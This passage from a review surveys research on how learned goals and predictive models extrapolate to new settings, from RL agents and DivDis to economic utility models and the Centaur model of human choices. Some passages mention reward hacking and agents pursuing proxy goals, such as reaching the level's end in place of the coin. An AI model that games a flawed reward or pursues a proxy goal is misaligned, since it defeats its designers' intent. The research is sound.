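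Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a larger set of agents and found the opposite tendency, that shape generally mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects with particular shapes and colours, with some of the agents trained on two objects in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair. The two results suggest that no fixed rule about shape and colour applies across tasks and networks.

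The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often. On pairs not used to calculate the scores, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest goal alone may not be enough to predict its behaviour.

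### Finding both goals and asking about them

Designers can also look for the different goals that fit the training data before choosing one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general problem with the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because the two happened together. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. This is called "model splintering", when features that used to occur together no longer do. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

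Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. An agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no rewards. ACE compared the agent's images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at an example of each and choose between them. If no one chose, the agent could maximise the average of the two.

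| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Averaging helped because the two goals are largely compatible. An agent can often get the coin on its way to the right. The lava example is harder because no route both takes the shortcut and avoids the lava.

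Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem. That seems too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They also used the chosen reward to train that agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, while the standard agent got no such training. The reward made the extra training possible, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from just getting used to the new levels.

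Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a published method, DivDis, for image and text classifiers. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise the animals or just the backgrounds. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, and minimises

errors on labelled data + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ × (imbalance penalty)

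The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second uses unlabelled photographs from the new setting, and is lowest when one head's predictions give no information about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another could be using the same feature. The third term stops a head from putting nearly all the new photographs into one class. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right.

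In one test, every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis with two heads was 82.4% accurate. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because labels can't select the right explanation if neither network has learned it. On tumour images from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods.

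DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity photographs, with 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. An earlier method, JTT, reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with labels for each group, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy. DivDis also needs unlabelled data from the new setting, such as pictures of lava, which a designer who doesn't expect lava won't collect.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some common losses for training models to disagree are inconsistent, which means that minimising them doesn't guarantee maximum disagreement. DivDis uses mutual information instead, so the finding doesn't apply to it directly.

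Recent work also applies uncertainty about rewards to other training methods. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's preferences between outputs. A wide distribution means that many rewards still fit those preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes learning less from the written reward where it is likely to be wrong. This requires recognising where the reward is likely to be wrong, which is difficult when the designer has overlooked something.

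### Whether caution prevents anything new

An objection to worst-case planning, as to MOPO's penalty, is that it keeps an agent from trying anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In the path example, suppose the unfamiliar cells could be worth −10, 0 or +10 each, so that the short path would score −15, 15 or 45. A worst-case planner would still take the long path, even if +10 had a probability of 99%.

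Minimising the largest regret leads to a different choice. If the cells are worth −10, crossing them scores 26 points less than avoiding them. If they are worth +10, avoiding them scores 34 points less than crossing them. The largest regret is therefore smaller for crossing, so the planner crosses the new terrain. With the original weights of −10, 0 and +1, the largest regret is 26 for crossing and 7 for avoiding, so the planner avoids the lava.

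Regret also removes the reference-point problem, because subtracting the same amount from every path's reward leaves the differences between paths unchanged. But it ignores probabilities, as worst-case planning does, so the planner would cross even if −10 were far more likely than +10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to select training levels under a known reward, so their results don't show how well it works for choosing between uncertain rewards.

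*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) partly answers the objection that caution makes an agent useless. It describes an idealised pessimistic agent with a mentor and proves that, with enough pessimism, the agent very probably avoids causing events that have never happened before, while still performing at least as well as the mentor. However, the agent avoids good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, and the paper gives no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

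Asking for help can be better than either crossing the lava or avoiding it. If the three original lava weights are equally likely, a planner that learned the true weight first would score 15, 11 or 18, averaging 14.67, while one that didn't ask would take the long path and score 11. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, an answer would raise the expected score from 13.65 to 14.95, so asking would be worthwhile if it took less than 1.3 steps.

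Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can learn this way even when some mistakes are permanent. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. Both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, so its average loss and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, an agent that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps would ask only 1,000 in its first million.

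The agent can take on unfamiliar situations and gradually need less help, but only if it has a mentor available and can tell which states are similar. For example, a robot whose classifier labels lava as a target would have no reason to ask the mentor for help.

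## Predicting human choices in new settings with utility models

In the cases so far, a reward or utility function guided an agent. Economists also use utility functions to predict what people will choose, and they face a similar problem when the setting changes. For example, someone who has watched people choose between small prizes may want to know how they would choose between large ones.

Many experiments on this question use lotteries with two possible prizes. Participants report their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value as much as the lottery. If someone values an even chance of 100 or nothing as much as 25 in cash, their certainty equivalent for that lottery is 25.

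### From a utility curve to a prediction

Expected utility, the rule that planners use to choose actions, can also predict this number:

certainty equivalent = u⁻¹[p × u(z₁) + (1 − p) × u(z₂)]

Here z₁ is the larger prize, p is its probability, z₂ is the other prize, u gives the utility of an amount of money, and its inverse u⁻¹ turns utility back into money. A common choice is u(z) = z^α, which has only one parameter. If α is below 1, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, so the model predicts cautious choices.

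Suppose α = 0.5. The utility of 100 is 10, so an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, which is the utility of 25. An even chance of 10,000 or nothing has an expected utility of 50, which is the utility of 2,500.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, replaces the probability p with a decision weight. In one common version, the weight is

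w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The parameter γ controls how much the weights differ from the probabilities, and δ shifts weight towards or away from the larger prize. If γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and u(z) = z, a 5% chance of 100 is worth 18.7 rather than 5, and a 95% chance is worth 81.3 rather than 95. The same person could therefore pay too much for a lottery ticket and too much to remove a small risk. A separate exponent for losses brings the total to four parameters.

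*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) reports that cumulative prospect theory improved on a simple benchmark by more than expected utility did, but still fell well short of perfect prediction. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable for any model that makes one prediction per lottery, because people value the same lottery differently.

### Why a decision tree cannot predict more than 100

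A decision tree sorts its training lotteries into groups with questions such as "is the larger prize above 50?" and predicts the average reported value in each group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. If the largest prize in training is 100 and nobody values a lottery above its largest prize, none of these averages can exceed 100. The forest will therefore predict at most 100 for an even chance of 10,000 or nothing.

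The utility model's prediction of 2,500 is more plausible, but it is right only if the same curve holds at high stakes. The curve u(z) = 1 − e^(−0.0244z) also gives a value of 25 for the first lottery, but only about 28 for the second. More lotteries with prizes up to 100 could show which curve fits better in that range, but not whether it also fits larger prizes. With α = 0.5, the model predicts that people value an even chance of any prize at a quarter of that prize. Experiments in China by Fehr-Duda and colleagues found that relative risk aversion increases with the stakes, which would make this fraction smaller for large prizes.

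### Training on one group and testing on another

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2023), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues measured how well such predictions carry over to new experiments. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants, called subject pools, in 14 earlier papers. Each pool had between 72 and 8,906 observations, and the researchers converted all prizes to dollars.

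They compared expected utility and CPT with two "black boxes", a random forest and kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts mainly from the training lotteries most similar to the new one. In the version they used, the prediction falls towards zero for a lottery far from all the training lotteries.

Within a single pool, the black boxes did slightly better. When the researchers trained on nine-tenths of a pool's data and tested on the rest, each black box made smaller errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, CPT's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

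For the transfer test, they trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 pairs. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors form a forecast interval. If the pools and any new pool are independent draws from the same population, the interval contains the error for a new pair with a probability of at least

2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 ≈ 81%

The table gives these intervals for three measures. The first is the root mean squared error in dollars. The second divides that error by the lowest error any method could achieve if fitted to the test pool. The third divides it by the error of the same method fitted to the test pool.

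| Method | Error in dollars | Relative to the best method fitted to the test pool | Relative to the same method fitted to the test pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| CPT, four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

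The lower ends are nearly the same, but the black boxes' upper ends are about twice as high in dollars and more than twice as high on the other two measures. Expected utility had the worst fit within pools but the lowest upper end on both relative measures.

The random forest beat CPT in about 35% of pairs, and in many others their errors were similar. But CPT's error was rarely much larger than the forest's, while the forest's was up to 32.8 times CPT's.

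Andrews and colleagues left the black-box models at their default settings because tuning them on the training pool made transfer worse. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the random forest's interval considerably, but the economic models still did better. The researchers found similar results when they treated each of the 14 papers as a single group.

### New people or new lotteries

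Flexible methods may learn quirks of one group that don't apply to the next, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, partly because CPT is itself quite flexible. They also repeated the test on 30 pools from a study in 30 countries. People in 29 of the pools valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the other valued 23 of them, so the pools differed mainly in who took part. In this test, the intervals for the error in dollars were indistinguishable across methods.

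Three imaginary pools illustrate the difference between a utility curve and a decision tree. In the first, people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3, and in the second they value the same lottery at 4. Trained on the first pool, both models predict 3 for the second, which is too low by 1. In the third pool, the lottery pays 20 with a probability of 10% and 10 otherwise, and people value it at 11. The utility curve predicts just under 11, while the tree still predicts 3, which is less than the smallest prize.

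To check this explanation on the real pools, Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to CPT's from the training and test lotteries alone. Information about the lotteries reduced the squared error of this prediction by 70%. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries. In three pools, only the probabilities varied. When one of those pools was used for training, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times CPT's, compared with 1.43 times for the other pairs of training and test pools.

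Data from those three pools can't show how a lottery's value depends on the size of its prizes, just as the corridor demonstrations couldn't show the effect of a left step. The economic models fill this gap by assuming the curve's shape. The three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%. Since the worst 5% of pairs determine the upper end of each interval, these pools may explain much of the black boxes' poor results there. They don't explain all of it, because the forest also did worse on average in the other pairs.

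### Models that could have fitted anything

The assumptions that help a model extrapolate also limit what it can fit. A model's completeness is its improvement over a simple baseline, as a share of the largest possible improvement. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) was 95% complete for a set of 25 lotteries. This could mean that CPT describes people well, or that it can fit almost any pattern of answers.

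To distinguish these explanations, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, test how well a method learns invented rules for valuing lotteries. The only constraints on each rule are that the value must lie between the two prizes and can't fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises. They give the method examples from a rule, then divide its average error on other lotteries by the error from using expected value. This ratio, which they call restrictiveness, is near 0 if the method can learn almost any such rule and higher if it excludes more of them.

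With 100 examples, three-parameter CPT scored 0.123. Fixing δ at 1, which leaves two parameters, raised the score to 0.584 with almost no loss of completeness on people's real answers. TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial data tables, scored 0.014, and a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent that could write and run code scored 0.025. All of these methods fitted the real answers about equally well, but the two-parameter model ruled out far more.

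The agent's instructions didn't specify what kind of model to write. It still wrote a utility model with weighted probabilities in all ten runs on the real human data, but in only 10% of cases on the invented rules. Like the program-writing systems that modelled games, it can produce a short explicit rule when one suits the data. But the human data are public, so they may have been in the language model's training data.

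This comparison doesn't test transfer, because the same 25 lotteries appear in the training and test data. A restrictive model will extrapolate well only if people don't follow the patterns it rules out.

### Adding theory to machine learning

Liang (2025) writes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting several kinds of behaviour, including choice under uncertainty. Researchers can also combine the two, for example by giving a learning algorithm a behavioural theory's predictions as extra inputs.

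*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to test such combinations. Teams received data on 210 choices between lotteries and had to predict how often people would pick each option in 60 more. Some problems hid the probabilities, and people learned the results of their choices as they went along.

The winner used gradient boosting, a method that builds many decision trees in succession. Its inputs included the predictions of a behavioural model called BEAST and features based on psychological tendencies. BEAST assumes that people respond mainly to the average payoff and to the chance that they will regret a choice. It doesn't share the main assumptions of expected utility theory or prospect theory.

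Plonsky and colleagues converted each entry's error into an equivalent number of observations. A score of 20 means that a researcher would have to observe about 20 people's choices before their average predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry without any behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20. The winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to the theory.

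They also compared theories on the problems that stated the probabilities, using only choices people made before they saw any results. The best version of CPT had about twice BEAST's squared error (0.0198 against 0.0100). Using CPT's predictions as an input to a random forest reduced the error only to 0.0190. A hybrid's accuracy therefore depended heavily on the quality of its theory.

The organisers and winners wrote the paper together, but the organisers released the test problems only after the deadline. All the problems came from the same space of possible lotteries, so the test cases were out of sample but not a new kind of lottery. The results show that theory helps when data are scarce, but not that a hybrid would pass Andrews and colleagues' harder test.

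*Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a newer hybrid, a network that trains first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. The real data lets the network depart from the economic model where that model is wrong. In option pricing, the network substantially outperformed both the economic model and networks trained only on real data.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

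Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in almost any experiment that can be written down. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict those choices, and called the result Centaur. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total.

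Binz and colleagues score each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to people's actual choices. On held-out participants from familiar experiments, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised models, including one based on prospect theory, 0.56. Centaur's score corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

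They then changed the experiments themselves:

| Change | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options with unknown payoffs instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur also captured behaviour in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. A version built the same way on a smaller language model did well near its training data but generalised less reliably. As with the pretrained video generators that extrapolated a lamp's swing, much of Centaur's ability to handle new cases may come from pretraining.

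The first two changes are fairly modest, because Centaur's training data included the same task with spaceships, as well as tasks with two options and with more than three. The third is a larger change, but it has no specialised model for comparison.

The specialised models were also at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each participant's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues fitted those parameters to the most similar training experiment. On the task with three options, the specialised model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each option the same probability, so it was not difficult to beat. The specialised models in these tests modelled learning from rewards, so the results don't establish whether Centaur would beat expected utility or CPT on unfamiliar lotteries.

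*Cross-Centaur* (2026) tests a different kind of transfer, in which a language model is given a person's behaviour in one task and predicts their behaviour in another. A model trained for this had lower errors than Centaur on all four reported measures, by 0.16 to 0.79. When the researchers shuffled the behaviour from the first task, its errors rose by at most 0.07, so most of its success seems to come from having learned how people in general behave in the second task.

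### Prediction without an explanation

Published criticism of Centaur has focused on what its predictions show about human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that Centaur would probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system can match human answers without reaching them as people do, and that its developers need to defend the assumption that matching behaviour is enough.

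Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on non-human behaviour. It predicted people's responses in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's responses with only 35%. This shows that its training made it specific to people. But the same method might have learned the artificial agent's behaviour if the training data had contained it, so the result doesn't answer the criticism in *Not Even Wrong*.

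Both criticisms are consistent with Centaur predicting well, and someone who only wants predictions may not need a mechanism. But without one, it is hard to say in advance where the predictions will stop working. A utility model at least makes explicit the assumption that has to hold, for example that the same curve applies to 100 and to 10,000.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a simpler model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't. In those choices, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

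The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts. This improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's 72.5. They fitted the simpler model to each of these participants separately, so its score doesn't show how well it would predict choices in another experiment.
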